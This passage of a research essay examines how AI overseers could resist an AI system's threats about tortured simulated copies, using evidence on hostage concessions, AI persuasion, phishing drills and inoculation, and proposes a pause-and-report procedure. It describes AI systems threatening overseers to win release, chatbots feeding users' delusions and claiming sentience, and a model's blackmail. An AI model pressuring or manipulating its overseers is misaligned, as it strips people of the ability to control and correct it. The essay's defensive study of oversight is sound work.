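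Neither side has fully accounted for where potential hostages were. More Americans than Italians may have been living and working in dangerous places, so simple totals can't show which nationality kidnappers preferred. The same problem affects the estimates of Brandt and colleagues. Jenkins notes that al-Qaeda groups carried out a number of the kidnappings after 2001 in former French North Africa, where continental Europeans were easier to find than Americans or Britons. Kidnappings of Europeans could have risen there even if no government had paid ransoms.

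The findings are partly compatible because the studies ask different questions. Brandt and colleagues ask whether kidnappings increase after concessions, while New America asks whether kidnappers choose victims whose governments pay. Ransoms could encourage and fund more kidnappings even if kidnappers take anyone they can find, a possibility Loertscher and Milton allow for. If so, a country that pays also endangers the citizens of countries that don't, and refusing does little to protect a country's own citizens. Some disagreement remains, because Brandt and colleagues think refusal did protect Americans and Britons in particular.

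In South America in the early 1970s, it is hard to separate the effect of a government's policy from other causes. Brazil released 15 prisoners for the American ambassador in 1969 and 40 for the German ambassador in 1970. Guerrillas then kidnapped the Swiss ambassador, and Brazil released 70 prisoners for him. Uruguay refused such demands, but kidnappings continued there too, many of them for publicity. Argentina's government also refused, so guerrillas turned to companies, and their ransom demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. A single kidnapping could bring in more than $1 million. Uruguay's guerrillas needed about 30 bank robberies to raise that much.

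By the mid-1970s, kidnappings had declined in all three countries, regardless of their governments' policies on concessions. Jenkins thinks this was mainly because the authorities destroyed the groups responsible, often with great brutality. HSToday's *A 50-Year-Old Terrorist Innovation Is Still Creating Life and Death Dramas* adds that embassy takeovers declined as embassies became virtual fortresses, and that people then credited the no-concessions policy for the decline. Protection can also lead terrorists to change tactics. Sandler and Arce report that terrorists switched from hijacking planes to kidnapping after American airports installed metal detectors in January 1973.

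Brandt and colleagues found that killing terrorists generally did not reduce kidnappings, and they attribute this to the dominance of religious fundamentalist groups. That makes it doubtful that the South American experience applies to more recent groups, though killing some of a group's members is different from destroying the group.

### What refusal costs the hostages

Refusal appears to make things worse for people already held hostage. According to New America, jihadist groups freed eight in ten hostages from the European Union, but only one in three Britons and one in four Americans. Loertscher and Milton found that these groups killed 47 percent of their American hostages and 12 percent of those from other Western countries.

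Policy may explain only part of the difference. The United States was at war with many of these groups, and some killed Americans out of revenge or to demoralise their enemies. Jihadist groups killed 32 percent of their British hostages, while other kidnappers killed 6 percent. This could mean that the captors' hostility matters more than British policy, but private ransoms also ended some of the cases that didn't involve jihadists. Some of the samples are also very small. Al-Qaeda and its affiliates took only eight of the Americans in New America's study and freed two of them.

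A government may still be right to refuse if doing so prevents enough future kidnappings. It can also refuse because ransoms pay for weapons and releasing prisoners undermines the courts. Jenkins thinks these reasons can justify the policy even if it deters nobody.

### Making concessions illegal

A government that doubts that it or its citizens will refuse to pay ransoms can outlaw payment. Italy did this in 1991 with a law that froze the assets of kidnap victims' families. Under Selten's model, kidnappers should give up once they know a family can't pay. But a desperate family may borrow money or hide it from the authorities, and a kidnapper who expects this still has a reason to try.

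Jenkins writes that Italy and Colombia both outlawed ransoms for a while, "with little apparent effect". He gives no figures and doesn't examine the 1991 law separately, so this is weak evidence about that law. He also warns that bans may drive negotiations underground and criminalize families for trying to save a relative.

Governments are now trying the same approach with ransomware, software that criminals use to lock or steal an organisation's data and demand payment. North Carolina and Florida already bar public bodies from paying. The United Kingdom plans a wider ban that would cover schools, hospitals, councils and operators of critical infrastructure such as power stations. The ban is not yet law, but the government will put it into its National Security Bill, according to the Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* (2026), published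 on 3 December.

The British plan has become weaker in some ways. Martin (2026), in *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements*, reports that the government had promised to develop a system requiring victims outside the ban to tell officials before paying a ransom, so that officials could block some payments. The new announcement does not mention that system. Medium and large organisations will have to report attacks within 72 hours, but will disclose payments only after making them.

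The ban may also fail to deter attackers because it can only deter those who know about it. The government will tell infrastructure operators privately that the ban covers them, but for security reasons it won't publish a full list. Martin asked how this would deter attackers who can't tell whether a victim is allowed to pay, and a spokesperson did not respond. Experts have also doubted that a partial ban would change whom criminals target, because criminals mostly attack whatever systems they can get into. A criminal who gets into a Florida town hall's network may never have heard of the state's law.

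Global payments have risen despite such measures. *Showing the Receipts* (2024) cites totals of $220 million for 2019, more than $983 million for 2021 and more than $1 billion for 2023. We can't tell from these totals whether refusing works, because they can grow even while a smaller share of victims pays, if criminals attack more organisations or demand more from each. The totals are also uncertain, because public records of individual payments capture far less than private analysis firms report, and many victims never come forward.

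A fair test of a ban would compare attacks on organisations it covers with attacks on similar ones it doesn't, before and after the ban began. It would also check whether the covered organisations stopped paying. The UK's new reporting rules could eventually supply some of this information.

### Keeping the negotiator and the decision-maker apart

Police forces use a more modest method that doesn't depend on anyone's pledge. In a siege, the person who talks to the hostage-taker is not the person who can grant the demands. It usually works like this:

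1. Officers surround the building, so that the hostage-taker can't leave and outsiders can't interfere.
2. A trained negotiator opens a line of communication and does all the talking.
3. When the hostage-taker makes a demand, the negotiator listens, asks questions and explains that someone else has to decide.
4. The negotiator's team reports the demand to a commander, who doesn't speak to the hostage-taker.
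5. The commander takes advice and decides, and the negotiator passes on the answer.

When only the commander can grant demands, the hostage-taker's pleas and threats go to a negotiator who has no power to give in. The commander gets a summary and can discuss it with others away from the shouting. Checking with the commander also takes time, which usually helps the police once they have surrounded the building. The negotiator can stay on good terms with the hostage-taker because the refusals come from somebody else.

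Nixon's press conference shows what can happen without this separation. An American official was on his way to Khartoum to talk to the captors when Nixon, who had the most authority to concede, publicly refused, and the captors heard him. His refusal left the official with little to discuss, though nobody can know whether the captors would otherwise have spared the diplomats.

The method has weaknesses. A commander who hears only the negotiator's account may get a distorted one, especially if the negotiator has become frightened or sympathetic. A hostage-taker who understands the arrangement may insist on speaking to whoever is in charge, or may threaten to kill someone before the answer comes back.

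There is some evidence that negotiation works, but less that dividing the roles contributes to its success. Dolnik (2003) compared sieges with kidnappings and found that most kidnappings lacked at least half of the conditions that negotiators traditionally look for, yet negotiators had resolved most of them successfully. These successes might have come from patience, training or a ransom as much as from dividing the roles. The case for dividing them rests mainly on police experience and the reasoning behind the practice.

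Separation also lets an institution keep talking while it refuses. In 1971, guerrillas in Turkey kidnapped four American airmen and demanded $400,000 and the broadcast of a manifesto. The Turkish government, with American support, agreed only to broadcast a summary. American officials still used the press to send messages to the kidnappers. The kidnappers freed the airmen and fled when they feared the authorities were about to surround them, so the threat of capture may have contributed more to the release than either the refusal or the messages.

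### How an overseer's position differs

Governments can survive breaking a pledge not to concede. The United States sold arms for hostages, suffered a scandal and went back to refusing. An overseer who releases a dangerous AI system may not get a second chance. The American concession rate after 2001, 10.7 percent, counts as firm for a government but would be disastrous for a laboratory. If overseers conceded at that rate, there would be about a 68 percent chance of at least one release in ten independent threats.

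The two sides can also negotiate the size of a ransom, while release is much harder to grant in part. Smaller demands, such as an extra hour of running time, are the ones an overseer is most tempted to grant. They are also more like ransoms, so the evidence that concessions encourage further demands is most relevant to them.

Governments give in to kidnappers partly because hostages have names, and families who can appear on television. Simulated copies have nobody outside to campaign for them, and the overseer has no evidence that they exist, which should make refusing easier. But a copy threat also makes decision-makers afraid that they are copies themselves, whereas a minister considering a ransom doesn't have to wonder whether they are the hostage. Separating the person who talks to the system from the person with authority to concede helps less here than in a siege if the system can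 convince the second person that it has copied them too. That person therefore has even more reason to stay out of the conversation.

A system on its developer's own computers is in some ways like a hostage-taker in a surrounded building. HSToday points out that kidnappers at large can kill their hostages and disappear, whereas hostage-takers under siege can't. The developer knows where the system is and can switch it off, unless it has already copied itself elsewhere. But, as in a kidnapping, the developer may have no way to find the alleged victims, and switching off the machine might not help them if they are somewhere else.

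Developers can also take away an individual's power to concede more completely than Italy could by freezing families' bank accounts. A family can usually find money somewhere, but an overseer who doesn't hold the release key can't hand it over, however frightened they are. A system that learns which colleagues do hold the key can still try to threaten them.

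## What training does for people under manipulation

Overseers who have no power to concede are still exposed to threats, because somebody has to read what the system writes. A laboratory could train overseers, and the colleagues who hold the release key, to resist a copy threat. There seem to be no trials of such training, so the evidence has to come from training against other kinds of manipulation, such as political persuasion and fraudulent email.

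### How persuasive are AI systems?

A short conversation with a language model can change many people's opinions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments in which 76,977 UK adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models, for about nine minutes on average. The most persuasive model, a version of GPT-4o, moved people's agreement with a statement by nearly 12 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group. A month after the first experiment, 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained.

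Models were most persuasive when told to supply plenty of facts, but the methods that made them more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. An overseer therefore shouldn't treat a mass of supporting detail as a sign that a story is true. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point to its persuasive effect, so hiding personal information from the system may not help much, at least against this sort of argument.

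*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. The models beat elite debaters, four of them world champions, by 4.6 points, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them didn't significantly improve their results.

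The AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters when the researchers limited it to about 50 words and made it wait a minute and a half. It normally wrote almost 300 words at once. With the limits, its effect fell from roughly 14 points to 10. A laboratory could put the same limits on the messages an overseer reads, and they would still work when the overseer was tired. They may do less against a threat, which can be frightening in only a few words.

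Most of this research measures opinions, which may be a poor guide to what people do. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, tested whether a model could get people to sign a real petition in two experiments with 14,779 UK adults. The conversation raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 points in the second.

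The models and strategies that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most petition signatures. Supplying facts was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of eight strategies for getting people to sign. A mixture of techniques, including emotional appeals, got the most signatures. So training that helps overseers find the flaw in an argument may not stop them from acting on it. Persuasion also changed behaviour mainly among people who already sympathised with the cause. An overseer who already worries about suffering in digital minds may therefore be easier to persuade to act than a colleague who doesn't. But signing a petition involves almost no effort or risk, so we can't infer from these experiments how many people would break a serious rule at work.

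Persuasion is much weaker when people can talk about whatever they like. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), 3,160 people used a chatbot for everyday tasks. One group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Over eight weeks, this moved their views by 0.034 standard deviations. A single, openly persuasive conversation moved another group's views by 0.36, about ten times as much. Forty percent of the first group never had a conversation that mentioned the policy.

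An overseer is more like the second group, because ordinary users can move on from a subject, but an overseer has to read the system's messages as part of the job.

In the role-played AI-box games, gatekeepers often released the person playing the AI. These gatekeepers were volunteers with little at stake, so the games are weak evidence of how professionals would act.

### Chatbot users who came to doubt reality

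Some people have come to believe that they live in a simulation after talking to a chatbot. The New York Times' *They Asked an A.I. Chatbot Questions. The Answers Sent Them Spiraling* (2025) describes Eugene Torres, an accountant in Manhattan. He and his mother said he had no history of mental illness that might cause breaks with reality. He had been using ChatGPT for spreadsheets and legal advice, and began discussing simulation theory with it after a difficult break-up. ChatGPT replied that the world existed to contain him and that he was waking up.

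Torres spent the next week convinced that he was trapped in a false universe. On ChatGPT's advice, he stopped taking his sleeping pills and anti-anxiety medication, took more ketamine, and cut ties with friends and family. He chatted with ChatGPT for up to 16 hours a day.

Torres began to doubt ChatGPT when he needed $20 for his subscription and none of its suggestions for getting the money worked. When he demanded the truth, ChatGPT answered that it had manipulated him and 12 other people, and that it was now reforming itself. Torres believed this too. He contacted OpenAI and the press, and came to think his mission was to protect a sentient AI's morality.

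Torres's case suggests that spotting manipulation may not be enough. He did spot it, but he kept talking to the same chatbot and accepted its next story. A practical failure in the outside world first made him doubtful, not a better argument about simulations.

Nobody was threatening Torres, but his case shows that text alone can lead someone to act on the belief that their world isn't real. A psychologist who read parts of the transcript suggested that people don't realise when a chatbot may have started role-playing.

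404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety* describes a later study of the same belief, in which a researcher played "Lee", a fictional user who thinks reality is a computer simulation, in chatbot conversations of up to 116 turns. GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro did worst. When Lee asked for help with a letter to his family, Gemini warned that his family were part of "the script" and might try to medicate him. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 became more cautious as the conversation went on, and Claude urged him to stop and call someone.

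The better results suggest that developers can reduce this danger, but they haven't removed it. *DelusionEval* (2026), which builds its tests from the transcripts of 18 users who reported such experiences, found that current chatbots still behave in ways typical of these conversations. Overseers also can't count on a model's good behaviour, because oversight is meant to catch models that behave badly.

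It is also unclear how much the chatbots are to blame. *Characterizing the spiral*, a review of the evidence, concludes that no reported case has established that AI caused a delusion. Someone who is becoming ill may talk to a chatbot more, and the chatbot may then make the illness worse.

### Phishing drills

Phishing emails trick people into revealing a password or opening a harmful file. Many companies send their own staff fake ones, and anyone who falls for one immediately sees a page explaining the warning signs. The idea is that people learn best just after making a mistake. Because companies can count who clicks, these drills measure what people do at work, which the persuasion trials mostly don't.

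Training people to resist manipulation has produced poor results. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) followed more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health through ten simulated attacks over eight months. Employees who received training had a failure rate only 1.7 percent lower than those who didn't. Having recently taken the compulsory annual course made no detectable difference. Most people spent a minute or less on the training page, so many barely received the lesson.

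An earlier study, *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Capkun, 2022), found that training could do harm. It followed more than 14,000 employees of a Swiss company for 15 months. Those who saw a training page after falling for a fake email became more likely to fall for later ones. One suggested explanation is that the page gave them a false sense of security. But the company also gave staff a button for reporting suspicious emails, and enough people used it quickly enough to detect new attacks. They kept using it throughout the study.

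*Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024) helps to explain these results. In a study at a partner company, the drills helped employees by regularly reminding them that phishing exists. The content of the lessons added little, and even the employees who fell for phishing most often didn't find it helpful.

This is a reason for a laboratory to prefer a one-line reminder before each session to a long annual course. The reporting button is also encouraging, because an overseer who receives a strange threat needs an easy way to pass it to someone else. We can learn less from the click rates, because phishing mostly catches people who are busy and not paying attention, whereas a copy threat would have the overseer's full attention.

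### Warnings about persuasion

A warning tells people that somebody may be trying to influence them, in the hope that they will be more careful, but it teaches no counterarguments. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested this with 3,208 Americans who then talked to a model that argued against their political views. The warning explained in a few sentences that models can sound confident, may present information selectively, and can be instructed to persuade or manipulate.

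The warning cut the change in people's attitudes by about half, or about two points on a 100-point scale. Telling people which side the model would take gave no significant extra protection, so a general warning may be enough. Orchinik and Rand measured attitudes straight after the conversation, so it isn't known how long the protection lasts.

Even a perfectly rational person may need more than a warning. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated a user who is unsure whether a claim is true. In each round, four things happen:

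1. The user tells the chatbot which way she leans.
2. The chatbot looks at two relevant facts.
3. If it is being sycophantic, it reports whatever best supports what she said.
4. She updates her belief by the rules of probability.

Each report multiplies the odds by only 1.5, but a user who takes the reports at face value will go from even odds to 99 percent confidence in a falsehood once she has heard 12 more reports for it than against it. Chandra and colleagues found that users who knew the chatbot might be sycophantic reached this point less often, but some still did, even when the chatbot reported only facts.

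A system making a copy threat can also choose which facts to mention, even though it is not trying to please anyone. It might describe progress in brain emulation accurately but leave out the obstacles. An overseer who knows the system is selective still has to guess what it left out, but a colleague outside the conversation can look that up.

### Inoculation

Inoculation adds practice to the warning. The psychologist William McGuire developed it in 1961 by analogy with vaccines. A trainer shows people a weakened version of an argument and explains what is wrong with it, to prepare them for the stronger version. An overseer might read a clumsy threat involving simulated copies of them, and then an explanation of why nobody can yet scan a living brain in enough detail to copy it.

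Reviews that pool many experiments support inoculation. According to *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026), a 2010 review by Banas and Rains found that the resistance it builds extends to arguments the training didn't cover. This matters for overseers, since no course could anticipate every variant of a copy threat. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a later review of 33 experiments with 37,075 participants, in which inoculation helped people tell good information from bad without making them distrust everything.

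Learning to recognise a trick doesn't always improve judgement, though. *AI Watchdog* also describes five studies of inoculation against emotional manipulation, with 7,286 participants. Inoculation helped people spot the manipulation, but it helped them tell true from false only if the researchers also prompted them to think about accuracy.

The protection fades as people forget the lesson. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens and colleagues, 2025) reports five experiments with more than 11,000 people. Written and video lessons could still work after a month, while the effect of a game seemed to wear off sooner. Short "boosters" that refreshed people's memory of the lesson helped the protection last. An overseer might go years before facing a copy threat, so a single course would probably be of little use by then.

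Most of these experiments used headlines, posts or videos, whereas an AI system can reply to the overseer's objections. It can also mix manipulation with useful work, so the overseer can't ignore everything it writes.

### Practice under stress

A frightened person may know what to do and still fail to do it. Stress training tries to prevent this in three stages. People learn how stress affects them, practise ways of coping, and then perform the task while trainers gradually increase the pressure. *The Effect of Stress Inoculation Training on Anxiety and Performance* (Saunders, Driskell and colleagues, 1996) pooled 37 studies with 1,837 participants and found that the training reduced anxiety and, to a lesser extent, improved performance.

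Training under realistic pressure seems to help people perform under pressure. Nieuwenhuys and Oudejans (2011), in *Training with anxiety*, studied 27 police officers who practised shooting. Some trained against an opponent who fired back with coloured soap cartridges, and afterwards they shot about as accurately under pressure as without it, while the others still got worse under pressure. The benefit lasted at least four months, but this was a small study of a physical skill that officers already had.

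Research on airline pilots better tests how people respond when an emergency surprises them. In *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*, Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) used a flight simulator to put 18 pilots through emergencies such as a stall. Nearly all the pilots responded well when the emergencies came in the form familiar from their regular tests. When the same emergencies came unexpectedly, their responses were slower and more varied, so their earlier success came partly from having learned the test.

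Varying the drills may reduce this problem. In *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events* (2018), Landman and colleagues gave one group of pilots predictable exercises and another group varied, unpredictable ones. The group with varied training did better in a later surprise test. Only 20 pilots took part, but the result fits what Casner and colleagues found.

An overseer who had rehearsed only Armstrong's version of the threat might not recognise the same tactic in a polite request for one more hour to spare a single simulated person. Drills should therefore vary the story, the tone and the size of the demand, and some should take place during ordinary work.

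### Which results should carry over?

A copy threat is rarer than phishing, more personal than a political argument and more philosophical than an engine failure. This makes it unlikely that any particular piece of content from these courses would help. The results most likely to carry over are those that don't depend on the subject:

- People forget training, and short reminders help.
- Reporting is easier to teach than detection.
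- Drills prepare people mainly for situations like the drills.

The effect sizes are much less likely to carry over. A warning that halves how much people's views on housing policy shift might work better against a copy threat, because the overseer has a job to protect and a strong reason to be suspicious. It might also work less well, because a threat of torture can cause fear that a discussion of housing policy rarely does.

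A laboratory can tolerate far fewer failures than a hospital can. A hospital benefits even if training prevents only one click in fifty, but a laboratory needs nearly every overseer to refuse nearly every time, and no result in this research comes close to that. Training is therefore useful in addition to removing overseers' power to concede, but it is a poor substitute for doing so.

### Should overseers learn the refutations?

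One kind of course would teach overseers why threats based on simulated copies fail, covering brain emulation, self-locating belief, decision theory and deterrence. A simpler course would teach them to recognise these threats and follow a rule, such as to refuse the demand, end the conversation and tell a colleague.

One reason to teach refutations is that people follow rules more willingly when they understand them. An overseer who has never heard of a copy threat may also be astonished by one, which helps the system making it. Inoculation seems to work partly because it includes refutations, and it can also protect people against new arguments.

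Teaching overseers refutations would invite them to debate the system, which is where AI is strongest. Even elite debaters could not match the models at full speed. Philosophers also dispute some of the refutations, so an overseer who thinks they must win the argument to refuse may feel obliged to concede when they can't answer the next reply.

The simpler course avoids this problem because an overseer can follow the rule even while losing the argument. The petition experiments are another reason to prefer it. If changing someone's opinion and getting them to act are largely separate, training should concentrate on what overseers do. Torres's case and the studies of emotional manipulation suggest that recognising a threat is not enough, so the course also has to teach overseers what to do when they recognise one.

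No experiment seems to have compared the two courses directly. Present evidence favours teaching overseers the rule and having them practise it, with just enough explanation to make it believable. In ten minutes, they could learn that nobody can copy a living brain, that the system gains by frightening them, and that experts will examine anything they pass on. Those who want the philosophy can read it later, away from the system.

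Trainers can teach overseers to recognize these threats by what the system asks for, which is also what the rule is based on. Overseers then only need to notice that a system is asking for something they are not allowed to grant and giving someone's suffering as the reason.

### Can the training do harm?

To train people against copy threats, a laboratory has to describe one to them. Some will find this upsetting, as some readers reportedly did with Roko's basilisk, but they are much more likely to sleep badly for a night than to become seriously ill. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the records of 215,712 people receiving mental health care. They found 28 whose psychosis had become worse with chatbot use, or about one in 7,700. The true number may be higher, since clinicians don't always ask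 about chatbots.

The people at risk would be hard to identify in advance. For 17 of the 28, this was their first psychotic episode, so asking about past psychosis would have missed them. Asking about any psychiatric medication would have caught 25 of the 28, but it would also exclude many healthy people and encourage staff to hide their medical history. Laboratories could instead let anyone decline the training without giving a reason, and move them to work that doesn't involve talking to the system.

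The problem may also extend beyond people with a diagnosis. *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (2026) suggests that delusions may be only the most severe form of a wider change in how chatbot users think about minds and machines. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 reports of harm collected by a support group. Of these, 102 described delusions, most commonly that the AI was conscious (47 reports). People chose to send in these reports, so they can't show how common such beliefs are, but they suggest that AI consciousness may be the part of a copy threat people find easiest to believe.

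Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied 391,562 messages from the conversations of 19 users who reported psychological harm. Chatbots presented themselves as sentient in about a fifth of their messages, and much more often in longer conversations. Long conversations may encourage such claims, or the claims may keep people talking. Either way, it seems safer for a laboratory to run the exercises from short written scripts, with a human trainer in the room, than to let a model improvise threats for an hour.

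Overconfidence is harder to see than distress. Someone who has refused ten practice threats may conclude they are immune and stay in a conversation they should leave. The Swiss phishing study supports this concern if a false sense of security explains its result. Trainers can reduce the risk by teaching that leaving early is the correct response and by not rewarding people for arguing well.

Training material can also leak. Anthropic traced its model's blackmail to internet text about evil AIs, and publishing a library of realistic threats based on simulated copies would add to that text. Laboratories can publish the rule and the test results while keeping the scripts private and out of their models' training data.

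The most serious risk for oversight is that people learn to dismiss true reports, but the evidence on this is fairly reassuring. The warning tested by Orchinik and Rand did not significantly reduce people's trust in AI, and *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) reports a similar result for briefings on manipulation strategies. However, 15 percent of people in the groups that received those briefings dropped out, mostly while reading them, compared with 8 percent in the other groups. Employees on a compulsory course could stop paying attention instead.

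Neither study asked people to judge a strange but true report from an AI system. An overseer trained only on threats might learn that any mention of suffering copies is a trick. Drills should therefore include honest warnings, some of them disturbing, and trainers should check whether the overseer reported each warning and refused the demands.

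## A written procedure for overseers and how to test it

Overseers need a rule they can follow while frightened, so it should fit on one page. They can follow the page below without deciding whether simulated copies exist or which decision theory is correct. No laboratory is known to have used it, so the case for it rests on the reasoning behind each line and on procedures people already use in similar emergencies.

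### The procedure

These steps apply if a message from the system makes harm to anyone depend on your decision, or questions whether you are real. They also apply if you notice that the system has partly convinced you to break a rule.

1. Don't reply. Don't argue or bargain, even if the request is tiny.
2. Press pause. This ends the session, saves the system's state and sends it a standard closing message.
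3. Check that the log has kept the exact words. On the form, write the time, what the system asked for, any deadline it gave, and anything you have already done for it.
4. Phone the duty officer, who has not read the conversation. Read out the form, but don't repeat the system's reasons.
5. Leave the desk. A colleague will take over, and someone will talk with you today. Nobody will penalise you for a false alarm or for admitting that you were tempted.
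6. Remember that you can't release the system, give it more time or access, or change its logs. The duty officer can't either.
7. Leave any changes to the scheduled review. No conversation with the system can start a review or bring one forward.

### Ending the conversation and keeping a record

A system can spend several messages frightening an overseer before it asks for anything, so the procedure applies even when the system has made no demand. The overseer gains little by replying, and even a short answer can show the system which kind of pressure gets a reaction.

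Many workplaces have a one-page procedure for bomb threats. CISA's *Bomb Threat Checklist* (2025), from the US government's cybersecurity and infrastructure agency, covers threats by phone, letter and email. An employee who gets a threatening call writes down the exact words, signals to colleagues to listen in, notifies the site's decision-maker and fills in a form about the caller. The employee doesn't have to work out whether there is a bomb, and everyone treats the threat as serious until someone proves otherwise. A separate local plan covers when to evacuate.

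CISA tells employees who receive a bomb threat by phone to keep the caller on the line for as long as possible, whereas an overseer would press pause. The caller might reveal where the bomb is, and CISA's form includes questions about that. A laboratory already knows where its system is and has a log of every word, so a longer conversation would mostly expose the overseer to more pressure. CISA's advice on threatening emails is a closer match. It tells employees to leave the message open, stay logged in, take a copy and notify the decision-maker.

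The exact wording matters because a shaken overseer may remember the threat and forget the demand, or the other way round. Engineers and philosophers can study the full log later, but they should have no power over the system's permissions. The people who do have that power should see only the form. Police separate negotiators from commanders for a similar reason.

Pausing the system is better than deleting it, because deletion would destroy evidence and, if the system is running other minds, possibly those minds too. Deletion would also punish an honest warning as harshly as a threat. Reviewers can still decide to shut the system down for good once they know whether it made a threat or an honest warning.

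The overseer leaves the desk because someone who stays may spend the rest of the shift going over the argument alone. Talking to colleagues also gives them a chance to notice if the overseer has started to believe the argument.

### Power to stop, but not to concede

Armed forces use a two-person rule for nuclear weapons. Nobody may be alone with one, and both people must understand the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. A laboratory can likewise require two people in different departments to approve a release. It shouldn't apply the rule to pausing, because an overseer shouldn't have to find a partner before stopping a dangerous system.

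Missile crews also follow an order only if it carries a code matching one they already hold, however persuasive the message is. Similarly, a change to an AI system's permissions should take effect only if it arrives through the laboratory's approval software with the required signatures. If the AI tells an overseer that the safety board has just approved its release, the overseer doesn't need to check or act on the claim, because a real approval wouldn't come through the conversation.

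Authentication shows who sent an order, but not whether the sender was frightened or deceived when they signed it, which is why the procedure includes a scheduled review. If reviewers meet on the first Monday of the month, a threat that arrives on a Wednesday night can't hurry them, and they have time to learn what engineers found. The schedule also delays good changes by up to a month.

### What European law requires

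The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, already contains part of this arrangement. Its duties on human oversight apply to "high-risk" systems, which include some used for biometric identification. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, developers must design these systems so that overseers can:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and spot unexpected behaviour
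- stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output
- disregard or reverse that output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a halt in a safe state

According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the organisation using the system must also choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. It must keep the system's logs for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay. A duty officer in Europe would need contact details for the provider and the authorities on the form.

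The procedure is consistent with the word "authority" because the overseer keeps all the powers that Article 14 lists, which are powers to stop a system or disregard it. The procedure takes away the authority to give a system more freedom, which neither article requires an overseer to have.

Article 14 also includes a two-person rule. When a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, such as their face, nobody may act on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Some police and border work is exempt. An explanatory recital, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, allows both people to come from the same organisation and one of them to be the system's operator. This arrangement may be enough to catch a mistaken match, but it is too weak for a copy threat, because the operator is the person the system has been talking to.

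These duties do not apply yet because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for high-risk uses that the Act lists directly. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for these uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), systems in the first group that are already on the market by the 2027 date are exempt unless someone substantially modifies them later. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

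Even then, the duties may not apply to a laboratory studying a model it hasn't released. Neither article mentions threats or manipulation, so an organisation could comply with both and still have no plan for a copy threat.

### Rules for AI models that face persuasive arguments

AI developers have had to solve a similar problem, because users constantly try to talk models out of their rules. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, ranks instructions by source. OpenAI's fixed rules come first, then instructions from businesses that build on its models, then instructions from users. Text from a web page or a tool has no authority unless instructions from one of these sources give it some. The software around the model labels the source of each message, so a user can't gain OpenAI's authority by claiming to be OpenAI.

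A lower-ranked message shouldn't change how the model interprets a higher-ranked rule, whether the message gives an order, warns that thousands of people will die, or offers a clever reason why the rule doesn't apply. The model should generally refuse to argue about it. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe an August update to the document but list no changes concerning this rule.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, goes further by telling Claude to stay firm when it meets a seemingly compelling argument for breaking one of its hard constraints, though Claude can admit that the argument is interesting. It also says Claude should treat a conclusion that seriously conflicts with values most people share as a sign that its reasoning has gone wrong.

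OpenAI's rule is easier to follow because it doesn't depend on how good the argument is. Anthropic's approach more directly addresses the situation where someone has already listened and begun to agree, so the overseer's page treats being half convinced as a trigger. This trigger can also make a good, honest argument look suspicious, but an overseer can pass the argument on, which a model in the middle of a conversation often can't do.

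OpenAI also has a separate process for changing its rules. According to its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone at the company can propose a change, and final updates need approval from people in many departments. A user with a strong objection can submit it as feedback, but can't change a rule by winning an argument with the model. The scheduled review gives overseers the same kind of process.

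Under one of OpenAI's rules, a model should default to doing nothing when two of OpenAI's highest rules conflict. This rule would need adapting for overseers, because doing nothing could mean leaving a threatening system running. The procedure therefore makes a paused system the default.

### Rules for staff

A brief search in early December 2026 found no AI developer that had published rules for what staff should do if the company's own AI system tries to manipulate them. Companies may have such rules and keep them private, which would make some sense because a system could read published rules.

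The nearest published example is GPAI Policy Lab's *Protecting Cognitive Integrity*, which sets rules for the group's own employees, who use AI every day. They may not ask an AI to make value judgements for them or have metaphysical conversations with one at work. They must stop if they have spent more than 90 minutes with an AI on the same high-stakes topic without talking to a human. If they notice a warning sign in themselves, such as feeling that the AI always confirms their intuitions, they must stop using it for that task and tell a colleague or manager.

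The group wrote these rules to prevent a slow loss of judgement rather than to resist threats, and describes them as a first version open to criticism. One reader asked whether the time limit would apply to someone redrafting an essay in response to an AI's criticisms, which can take longer than the limit and do no harm. But two of the ideas suit overseers well. A fixed time limit works even for someone who hasn't noticed anything wrong, and a ban on metaphysical conversation gives an overseer a simple reason to stop when a system asks how sure they are that they are real.

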